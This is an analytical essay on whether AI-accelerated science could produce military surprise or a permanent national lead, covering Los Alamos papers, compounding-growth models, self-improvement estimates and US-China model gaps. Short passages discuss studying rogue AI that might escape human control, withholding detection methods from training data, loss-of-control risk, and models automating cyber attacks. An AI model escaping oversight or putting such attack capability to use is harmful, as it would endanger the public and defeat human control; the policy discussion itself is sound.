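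Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* repeated the example with larger figures. It gave the number of attempts for a few hundred dollars as "tens of thousands", but the paper's figure is one thousand. It also put the cost of the human team at millions of dollars, but the paper's estimate is perhaps one million.

Even with the right numbers, the calculation shows only how little the machine has to achieve, not that it will achieve it. Four million attempts are no more likely to succeed than one if they all share the same mistaken approach. Generous and colleagues cite research suggesting that groups of AI agents can explore a wider range of concepts than small human teams, which would help. Pruet and colleagues go further, concluding from the past decade that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing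 power and data. This is a bold extrapolation, and a state can't know in advance how much computing power would be enough.

Mathematics has since provided an example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's Claude model. It runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and independent checkers certified it within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026). Specialists had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, and the proof was quick to check even though no person yet fully understood it.

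Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so the proof was not a military breakthrough and does not in itself give anyone a way to break codes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also cautions that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

That caution applies to the problems Generous and colleagues list as easy to check: codebreaking, the design of shaped charges (explosives that focus their force) and new ways of identifying undersea vehicles. Codebreaking clearly qualifies, because anyone can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give the original number. The other two are doubtful. A computer can screen designs for a shaped charge, but someone eventually has to test one by detonating it. A detection method may work on old recordings but fail in a noisy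 ocean against a submarine whose crew is trying to hide. In such fields, AI could reduce the number of tests needed, but each test would still be expensive. According to Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), AI still gives its best results where a machine can check the answer, and most of the advances relevant to American security have so far been in cybersecurity.

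### Discovery inside a data centre

Large research programmes used to be hard to hide because they needed a lot of people and money. Pruet and colleagues note that this dependence on people gave states "a measure of transparency useful for stability". A government could watch where a rival's experts went, what they published and what facilities they built. If AI agents do the work inside a data centre, a satellite may still show the building and its power supply, but not whether the machines are serving customers or looking for flaws in American codes.

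Pruet and colleagues treat whether AI-accelerated science will bring surprise as an open question. They say the conditions for strategic surprise depend on whether AI will make significant discoveries possible "in a datacenter with minimal observability". If it does, the traditional indicators would erode, though new ones might emerge.

Secret discovery is older than AI. Pruet and colleagues recall that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before anyone published it. The work took only a few clever people and gave outsiders very little to notice. AI could allow more of science to be done this way. It could also let a rival rediscover an American secret about algorithms or weapons physics without stealing a document, since anyone clever enough can work out facts about the physical world.

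Analysts would also lose a way to assess rivals. Generous and colleagues point out that American scientists could once judge what foreign scientists might achieve by looking at their own work, because everyone relied on the same mathematics and faced the same shortage of talent. If ten good American teams had failed at something, a rival had probably failed too. But Generous and colleagues know of no theory that predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might find, so an American failure would be poor evidence about a rival with more machines or better methods.

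Pruet and colleagues suggest new indicators. One, National Inference Compute, would measure how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce continuously. Another, Compute Mobilization Latency, would estimate how long a government needs to turn its country's computing power to a national purpose. These measures could show how large a secret search a rival can run, but not what it is searching for or whether it has found anything.

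Secrecy of this kind lasts only while the discovery remains on a computer. A codebreaking algorithm might be ready to use almost immediately, but a new missile needs factories and flight tests, which intelligence agencies already look for.

### A century of undersea sensing in ten years

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to show what a faster pace of science could do. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on their ballistic missile submarines being hard to find. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class boats. Construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century.

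If undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030, by 2040 the science will reach the level planners had expected in 2130. Pruet and colleagues calculate that, before the last boat first deploys, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's planned life, which implies a retirement date of around 2080.

Even a modest acceleration of science, if sustained, would undermine the assumptions behind a weapon that has to last for half a century. If the pace increased tenfold from 2030, the science otherwise expected by 2080 would arrive in 2035. If the pace only doubled, that science would arrive in 2055, when the boats would still have about 25 years to serve.

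But "a century of progress" would not guarantee a working detector. Sensing might run into physical limits, and some of the same science could help designers make submarines harder to find. Pruet and colleagues identify a possible route through superconductors, which are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. Superconductors that worked at higher temperatures would be more practical outside a laboratory. AI has begun to show promise in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues say that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

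A state that found the right material would still have to manufacture it, build sensors and spread them across large areas of ocean, and other navies would have a good chance of noticing. The example shows why faster science could threaten deterrence, but it is a poor example of a discovery that stays hidden until it is too late.

### The attacker's own delays

Generous and colleagues compare the speed of an adversary's science with the speed of American procurement, but the adversary also has to procure equipment. If China discovered in 2035 how to track submarines and took ten years to deploy the technology, the United States would have much of that decade to respond, provided it noticed. The argument for surprise is therefore strongest where the discovery itself provides most of the capability, as with codebreaking and cyber attacks, or where armed forces can exploit it with equipment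 they already own.

Armed forces may also be slow to use what AI offers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mostly on how well an organisation absorbs it. He compared a force that can't absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet wrote in *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum on Building the Future* (June 2026) that collective understanding of how to use AI was not keeping up with the models. Both remarks apply to China as much as to the United States, although Generous and colleagues believe that China's AI companies already work much more closely with its armed forces than American companies do with theirs.

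American procurement may not stay slow either. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Brandon Williams (2026), head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, writes that the nuclear weapons complex has struggled for decades to respond quickly to "technical surprise" when warheads take years to develop. He wants to use AI to speed up weapons development too. Scientists at Los Alamos, which his agency oversees, combined generative AI with 3D printing to make Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. He says the approach can produce solutions in a fraction of the usual time and cost.

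Aires Tide is not a warhead, and Williams accepts that no single technology will solve the whole problem. But if the method works for even part of the arsenal, the two timelines will diverge less than Generous and colleagues fear.

### What the authors ask for

Generous and colleagues want the national laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would look for new military technology and for ways to defeat existing American weapons. They argue that the search has to be large because an adversary who can check answers with little effort may make an enormous number of attempts and needs only one to succeed. They also think the United States can learn what such a search would find only by conducting one.

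They support this with "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are using, or soon will use, supercomputers to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in critical military technologies every week. By "breakthroughs" they presumably mean candidate ideas, since nobody makes actual breakthroughs at that rate. They cite no evidence that any country has such a programme.

A factory like this would both warn the United States about threats and invent them. A rival that learned of it could reasonably conclude that American agents were looking for ways to defeat Chinese or Russian weapons, and might build its own factory for the same reasons that Generous and colleagues give.

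They also ask for closer partnerships between the national security agencies and AI companies, to bring the most powerful models into defence work. OpenAI would obviously benefit. Its *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) said that frontier AI could help "compress decades of scientific progress into years" and described the company's work with the national laboratories. OpenAI presents this acceleration as a benefit, while Pruet and colleagues treat it as a possible source of instability.

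If AI found weaknesses in the present nuclear deterrent, modifying the old systems might take too long or might not work. Generous and colleagues think it safer to prepare many different means of attack, including some that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy. They write that by constantly innovating, the country "could likely always maintain" the ability to retaliate with consequences no aggressor would accept. They admit that this could invite a destabilising arms race. They fear surprise and warn that the present system might be unable to keep up, but they do not think a surprised United States would necessarily be helpless.

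Other requests concern dangers that a faster weapons programme would not remove. A rogue AI, meaning a capable system outside human control, might not respond to threats of retaliation. Generous and colleagues want to study such systems under realistic conditions on a computer isolated from other networks, with teams and equipment ready in case one escapes. They also want to stop training AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour, a practice they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans.

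They also favour international rules. A lead of several months might tempt a rival to strike data centres, so they want clear norms on whether AI infrastructure is a legal target, measures to build confidence between governments, and possibly treaties on military AI. They describe these as imperfect but worthwhile.

Pruet and colleagues mainly want large, careful studies of how much the latest models speed up science, and want AI companies to share technical information with the people responsible for security. They compare such sharing to the help nuclear scientists gave the first theorists of deterrence.

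### What the authors concede

Writing in November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that this should not reassure anyone, because a country would keep such a discovery secret. They are right about the secrecy, but it means the lack of public reports is consistent with either a hidden breakthrough or no breakthrough at all.

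The nearest candidate since then is probably Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that Bessent and Chen both named. Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* described reports that the model could find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws without human help, in systems that banks and public utilities depend on. Mythos fits the theory in one respect, because machines can easily check whether a software attack works. It otherwise fits badly, because an American company built and announced it and, according to the commentary, a senior American official said that OpenAI and Google were not far behind.

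Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially accelerate science is getting stronger, but they find very few measurements of its effect on science and "no sound ability to project into the future". They cite Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down. Researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it.

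They do not conclude that governments should wait. If AI does speed up science, a government that assumes it won't will be in growing danger while its caution looks prudent, and they suggest that uncertainty may have created "a period of false stability". They also consider the exact date fairly unimportant, because the debate is now over whether much more capable AI will arrive in two years or ten, and security institutions take longer than that to change. This is the best answer to anyone who wants proof first. It justifies preparing for surprise, but it doesn't show which preparations are worthwhile, and building a factory for inventing weapons is more dangerous than studying how AI affects science.

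### Pruet and the arms race

Eight months before the Los Alamos paper appeared, the laboratory's magazine asked Pruet whether there was an international arms race over AI (Dickman, 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*). He first gave the usual reasons for thinking there was: AI was increasingly likely to give nations "strategic and potentially decisive advantages", and China had launched a national strategy within months of seeing a computer defeat its best Go player in 2017.

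Then he said he was "increasingly uncomfortable viewing this through the lens of a traditional arms race". Many people he respected believed that AI posed enormous risks to humanity, and he cited credible reports that China's leaders had come to agree and were trying to balance the risks rather than recklessly seek advantage. Managing those risks might require new kinds of international agreement. Asked later how the recent progress made him feel, he answered, "Like we're behind." He was referring to how quickly institutions were adopting AI, and did not say that the United States was behind China.

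The institutions around him have been less hesitant. Los Alamos National Laboratory's factsheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, which lists a government affairs adviser as its contact, says "we're in a pivotal race to gain advantage" and calls for sustained investment in the laboratory. Williams denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China but says it is in a "capabilities race", and he wants to be able to field new nuclear weapons quickly. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, introduced the February paper in the same newsletter as Achiam. She acknowledged that experts disagree widely but warned that waiting for certainty could let competitors adapt first. She wrote that the countries that fare best may be those that move "before overhang turns into surprise", where overhang means the gap between what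 AI can do and what institutions use it for.

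## The argument that a lead in AI could become irreversible

Generous and colleagues fear that a rival will discover something first, but they think the United States could probably retaliate afterwards. Advocates of escape velocity go further and claim that the first country to build a good enough system for AI-driven discovery will stay ahead permanently, whatever it discovers.

### Escape velocity

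Lin and Stewart wrote in July 2026, "Whoever reaches it first in AI-enabled discovery will not be caught." In their view, earlier technologies changed what people could build, whereas AI changes how fast people learn what to build. They call compounding returns "the most predictable force in a strategic competition" and argue that a country that cut the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and measurement from years to months would win the next important technology and then the ones after it.

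The idea appears to have at least one supporter in government. The day after hosting the workshop, the policy group SCSP (2026) posted a video of Shawn Whitman, Principal Deputy Under Secretary for Science at the Department of Energy. According to the caption, he explained that whoever achieves escape velocity first "wins in a way that cannot be caught". The words may be his or the group's summary. SCSP was committed to urgency before the workshop, since it exists to help the United States win its technological and economic competition "between now and 2030".

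Officials at the workshop described AI agents that designed components for prototype flight vehicles, with human engineers checking the results. Production took months instead of years. This sounds like the Los Alamos test vehicle that Williams praised. The gain is real, but it would compound only if each round of discovery sped up the next. Lin and Stewart acknowledge that "the loop is not yet closed" and that the system neither refines itself nor coordinates work across laboratories, so escape velocity is still a forecast about an unfinished system. The Genesis Mission's roadmap calls for automation in 2026, autonomous work lasting several days in 2027 and facilities that improve themselves by 2028.

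Lin and Stewart think America's main advantage is the scientific data that its national laboratories have collected over decades, which no other country can match. Most of these data are currently unusable because researchers have not documented them properly, failed experiments stay in notebooks, and nobody wants to pay to organise them. But if these data are essential and China has nothing comparable, China is poorly placed to reach escape velocity first. Lin and Stewart could reply that China has an agency responsible for organising its data and the United States does not. That would be a good reason to fund data curation, but it would not come close to showing that China could build an uncatchable lead.

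### Earlier versions of the argument

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics and automate all labour, after which economies might grow by tens of per cent a year. He writes that within a decade at most, the leaders' economies "would trounce those behind". Robot factories could supply millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, so the leader would have more weapons as well as better ones. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow progress.

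An economy that grows by 30 per cent a year is almost 14 times its original size after ten years, while one that grows by 3 per cent is about a third larger. If two countries started with equal economies and grew at these rates, the first country's economy would end up roughly ten times the size of the second's. This assumes that the second country spends the whole decade without robot factories of its own.

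*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, makes a similar argument. Pruet and colleagues mention it alongside Aschenbrenner's essays as an examination of how rapid AI progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage. In such arguments, a lead of a few months matters because AI could advance so much in that time.

### What compounding shows

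Suppose two countries both double their AI capability every *d* months, and one is *L* months ahead. At any moment, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. A four-month lead therefore gives a larger advantage when capability doubles faster.

| Time in which both countries double | Leader's advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
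| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| Half a month | 256 times |

Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead can matter a great deal when progress is fast. But as long as the doubling time stays constant, the ratio between leader and follower also stays constant, and the follower remains four months behind.

Advocates may have accelerating growth in mind, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this idea to whole economies. Under ordinary growth, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. After artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, a country could invest its output in creating more AI workers, which would produce more output and so still more workers. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, and the largest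 economy would pull away from the rest. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

Its equation for a country's output is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace. Output rises without limit as *t* approaches 1/(*kY*₀), so the equation must stop holding before then. While it holds, a smaller country that follows the same equation is at an earlier point on the same curve. If that country is *L* months behind and the leader has *s* months left before its curve becomes vertical, the leader's output is 1 + *L*/*s* times the follower's. With a four-month lead, the ratio is about 1.2 when the leader has two years left, 2 at four months, 5 at one month and 41 at about three days.

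The ratio between the leader and the follower grows enormously, but the follower is still four months behind. When the leader hits a physical limit and its growth slows, the follower reaches the same limit four months later and the gap closes. Even with accelerating growth, the leader can keep its lead only if it stops the follower or has something the follower cannot get.

### What would stop the follower

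Lin and Stewart do not say which of these they expect. They call compounding returns predictable, which wrongly suggests that compounding alone would make a lead irreversible. The laboratory data could fill this gap in the argument, since a rival without them might be unable to repeat American progress. But Lin and Stewart cite the data as a reason to value American institutions, and do not argue that China could never repeat that progress without the data.

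Aschenbrenner's argument relies mainly on the leader's military superiority, which could make a temporary lead permanent only if the leader used or threatened force before the follower built its own robot factories. Any scenario in which a lead of months is decisive, such as *AI 2027*, requires the leader to take some similar action within those months.

Forethought describes more explicitly what a country would have to do to dominate through growth, without attacking anyone. The first difficulty is that other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the leader. The United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, and a country or bloc would need more than half to win this way. The United States and its allies together already produce that much, and Forethought thinks AI could plausibly lift the United States above half by itself.

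The harder problem is that a follower can copy technologies the leader had to discover, by taking products apart or training its models on the answers that the leader sells to the public. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad and give up a lot of income, because American AI would be most valuable when it directed workers and machines in places like Germany, and the resulting robots would then be in Germany.

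Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls is most likely to do this. Even then, the lead would end when the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up, unless the leader had first seized new resources. The main one would be solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth.

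One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the essay overestimates copying, because leaks and espionage happen at human speed and would not become a hundred times faster just because the leader's research did. If a secret takes a year to leak while the leader advances a hundred times faster than normal, the follower receives technology that is a hundred years of normal progress behind. This is a good point, but it applies best to a follower that has only human spies and engineers. A follower only a few months behind would have capable AI of its own to help it copy.

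*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), combined many of these forces in one model. It simulated a leader and a follower for 20 years under thousands of combinations of assumptions about imitation, investment, hardware and how much AI improves through use. The leader began 3 to 24 months ahead. In about a fifth of the runs, the two sides moved back towards parity. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

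These are shares of the combinations he tried, not probabilities. In 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases, he had assumed that a lead in AI technology would widen itself. He drew the parameter for this evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, where any value above zero means a self-widening lead, so about five-eighths of all his draws included that assumption. To set the top of the range, he supposed that only the leader had automated AI research and that a quarter of its extra speed survived imitation. He therefore assumed that the follower's research would not speed up as much as the leader's. The model is useful for working out what follows from that assumption, but it can't be used to test whether it is true.

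The other 4 per cent of cases did not need self-improving AI. In nearly all of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used the hardware to deploy more AI, and learned from deployment how to make the AI better. When Sytsma had the follower respond after the income gap reached five to one, a forceful campaign to restrict the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of these cases. The same campaign worked in only 12 per cent of cases where the technological lead widened itself.

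In his preface, Sytsma calls falling behind under these conditions "essentially permanent", but in his conclusion he says the outcomes need not be permanent and warns against using the analysis to justify aggressive competition. The conclusion fits the model better, because the model covers only 20 years and leaves out alliances and most other political responses.

### Whether ten times the computing power is decisive

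Computing power is the resource that a follower would most plausibly lack. Pruet and colleagues ask, without claiming to know, whether a country with ten times an adversary's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries at a "decisively faster pace". If the speed of discovery rose in proportion to computing power, that country would make discoveries ten times faster. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, it would be about three times faster. If laboratory tests set the pace, its lead might be hard to notice.

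Even a tenfold gap in AI chips can amount to a fairly short delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. A follower growing at that rate would reach the leader's present level in just under two years. If export controls held the follower to a doubling each year, it would need more than three years, and the gap would widen by about 65 per cent annually if the leader kept growing at the 3.3-fold rate. Continued denial of chips could therefore make a follower fall further and further behind, which would not happen if both sides' stocks compounded at the same rate.

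Pruet and colleagues find some evidence that scale matters. The first groups to reach important AI thresholds have spent enormously on computing, although better algorithms have also brought fast progress. Different abilities have tended to improve together, so the first group to cross one threshold may be the first to cross many. If the thresholds that matter for security need far more computing than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant unless they secured some kind of agreement. But a country that spent too much on the wrong kind of AI would lose ground to those that had invested more wisely.

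Two proposed measures, National Inference Compute and Compute Mobilization Latency, would help track how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly its government can redirect it. National Inference Compute counts output of a given quality because a large amount of text from a weak model may be worth less than a page from a strong one.

A country could look strong on the first measure and weak on the second. Suppose one country has ten times the output of its rival but needs six months to redirect commercial data centres, while the rival needs a week. In a month-long crisis, the rival may have more computing power to use, but in a ten-year competition the delay would hardly matter. Neither measure would show how much discovery a country gets from its computing power, which is the subject of the tenfold question.

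An advantage in AI might also appear suddenly. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where a move can look attractive until its consequences appear several steps later. If a little more computing power lets one side's AI plan eight steps ahead while the other's can plan only six, the first side can set a trap at the seventh step that the second will not see. They think such sudden gains would give a trailing state more reason to attack early, whereas gradual gains would give it little.

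### Whether AI research feeds itself yet

The claim that a lead in AI would widen by itself depends on AI research speeding up further AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, worked out how strong that effect would have to be. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, progress will accelerate without more researchers or chips. If the increase is smaller, progress slows unless developers keep adding researchers or chips.

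Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, growth has needed ever more research effort. In AI, greater efficiency counteracts this effect by producing better AI, which can do more of the research. To compare the two effects, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been around 9 per cent.

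On that estimate, the feedback has about three-fifths of the required strength. Each gain leads to another roughly 0.6 times as large, so the second follow-on gain is 0.36 times the original, and the total, including the original, is about 2.5 times the original gain. AI could therefore be speeding up AI research considerably without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the feedback has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

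The 9 per cent is a back-of-the-envelope figure based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The estimate is too rough to base a policy on the difference between 9 and 15 per cent.

Watching for sudden progress may not help much either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above one, and die away if it is below. A system could cross that threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could also be rapid below the threshold for other reasons, such as more spending on chips.

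AI companies and their observers disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI systems taking over a growing share of the company's development work. It says "We are not there yet" about a system that could design its own successor, but warns that one could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* agrees that AI will become central to AI development but predicts friction at every stage, with more repetition and waste as developers add more agents. It therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive.

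Computing power for experiments may be a bottleneck in AI progress, which would favour a leader with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If experiments limit the speed of progress, a follower with fewer chips could copy all the leader's ideas and still improve more slowly.

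Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not produce the escape velocity that Lin and Stewart describe. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish abilities that help improve algorithms from broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. For example, a country's AI might improve itself very quickly while its materials laboratories speed up far less, because new alloys need physical tests and algorithms mostly do not.

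### The case for putting speed first

The argument for speed can hold even if a permanent lead is unlikely. Suppose that delaying AI development for some months would bring benefits worth *B*, such as better-tested systems, but would raise the chance of permanent defeat by *p*. If the harm from defeat is *V*, speed is the better choice whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *B*. Because that harm would continue indefinitely, *V* could be enormous. If *V* is a thousand times *B*, a rise in risk of just over a tenth of a percentage point would justify going faster.

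This is a serious argument, and uncertainty strengthens it. An official who admits that a lead in AI may never become irreversible can still argue that a country can recover from wasted money but not from permanent defeat. Waiting for proof could also leave a country worse off, since Sytsma found that a follower generally did better by acting early than by acting forcefully later.

Lin and Stewart come close to this reasoning when they describe each month of slow science as "a month of compounding advantage forgone" and complain that the harm from inaction gets too little attention. Their proposals are milder. They want Genesis to choose a few concrete goals, and they want money for data curation and easier partnerships between laboratories and companies. Most of this would be worth doing even if no lead in AI could be permanent.

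The argument is easy to misuse because *p* is the risk that a particular delay adds. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that second place would be permanent has not shown that a one-month delay adds 10 per cent. If the leader is four months ahead and pauses for one, it is still three months ahead. If capabilities double every month, its advantage falls from 16 times to 8 times. That could matter a lot if the leader needed the larger advantage to stop its rival, but otherwise the pause shortens its lead by a month without making it lose the race. In April, Bessent claimed a lead of three to six months, so a short pause would be a very different decision from a long one.

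The argument also assumes that speed does not create other irreversible dangers. An official who counts a small chance of permanent defeat should also count a small chance of permanently losing control of an AI system. If hurrying raises that second chance by *q*, and losing control would do harm *W*, then speed is better only if *p* × *V* is greater than *B* + *q* × *W*. When defeat and loss of control are about equally bad, and both are much worse than *B*, speed is better roughly when it lowers the chance of defeat by more than it raises the chance of losing control.

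The argument also assumes that the rival would not slow down too. Bessent stated this explicitly when he said that China would not pause. If there were a 50 per cent chance that China would match an American delay, and a matched delay left the lead unchanged, the added risk would be half as large. *p* therefore depends partly on diplomacy, and a government can find out whether its rival would agree to slow down only by asking.

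Finally, the argument assumes that going faster puts a country further ahead. It may not if the rival can copy the results or speeds up in response. If the leader's breakthrough and the follower's copy both arrive three months earlier, the lead is as long as before.

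## The argument that leads erode and deterrence holds

Sceptics doubt that a leader in AI could keep its rivals from catching up. Chinese companies have so far reproduced American advances within months, and a new technology does little for a country until its businesses and armed forces learn to use it. A country that fell far behind would still have its nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### How far behind Chinese models are

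Most of the recent measurements put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This roughly compares the two countries, because the leading closed models are mostly American and the leading open ones mostly Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average delay was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one.

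Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's capability index. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later. On those scores, Kimi was about five months behind the two American companies.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Across cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

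Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 60. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, but warns that outside hosting companies may make open models perform worse than they should.

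Cyber attack is probably the field most relevant to military surprise. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.AI had released in June. On 70 short tasks, the model matched American models that were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

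These figures show no steady trend. The cyber gap narrowed on the British tests, but Epoch's general gap has widened slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. A newer result on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, from October 2026, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* claims a general gap of only two to three months but cites no measurement. If an American lead had already begun to widen by itself, one would expect China to be falling back by years, but none of the measurements shows this.

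### Copying from American models

American agencies believe Chinese companies have kept up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of this on 8 September 2026: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies allegedly reached the American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

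The agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to help train R1, the model that shocked Washington in 2025. They dispute R1's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which leaves out the value of the data. They also allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Companies had already complained, including Anthropic, which said in February that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

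The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI, and the Foreign Ministry attributed that progress to self-reliance, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. American companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, and Bessent used it to threaten sanctions. But the agencies named particular models and purposes, while the Chinese replies were general. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can copy answers and also do good engineering of its own.

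The agencies describe distillation as "the critical core" of these companies' work. If so, distillation supports the sceptics less than it first appears, because it works only while American companies sell access to their best models. Those American companies can check customers' identities, limit how much reasoning a model reveals, or give suspected copiers worse answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in an April 2026 memorandum that copies did not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

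A later test fits his view. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks, but far behind the leading American models. A follower can stay close to the leader by copying, but it can't get ahead that way.

### Why a few months might still matter

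A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast, and it may already matter a good deal. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds that a model will solve a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. An attack that needs ten such steps in a row would almost always fail with DeepSeek's model and would work about half the time with GPT-5.5.

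The public measurements may also miss the best American models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety, business or competitive reasons. Nobody else can distil a model that its owner keeps entirely private. But Chinese developers can keep models private too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

Chips are a better reason to doubt that the gap between American and Chinese models will stay small. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thought China was probably six months behind in models but years behind in chips. He estimated that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or controlled by American companies, and about 15 per cent was in China. That gap would matter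 most if the pace of AI progress depended on experiments.

A follower does not need the best model for every purpose, however. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A country with this model could do serious damage even if its rival had a better one.

### Adoption in the economy and the armed forces

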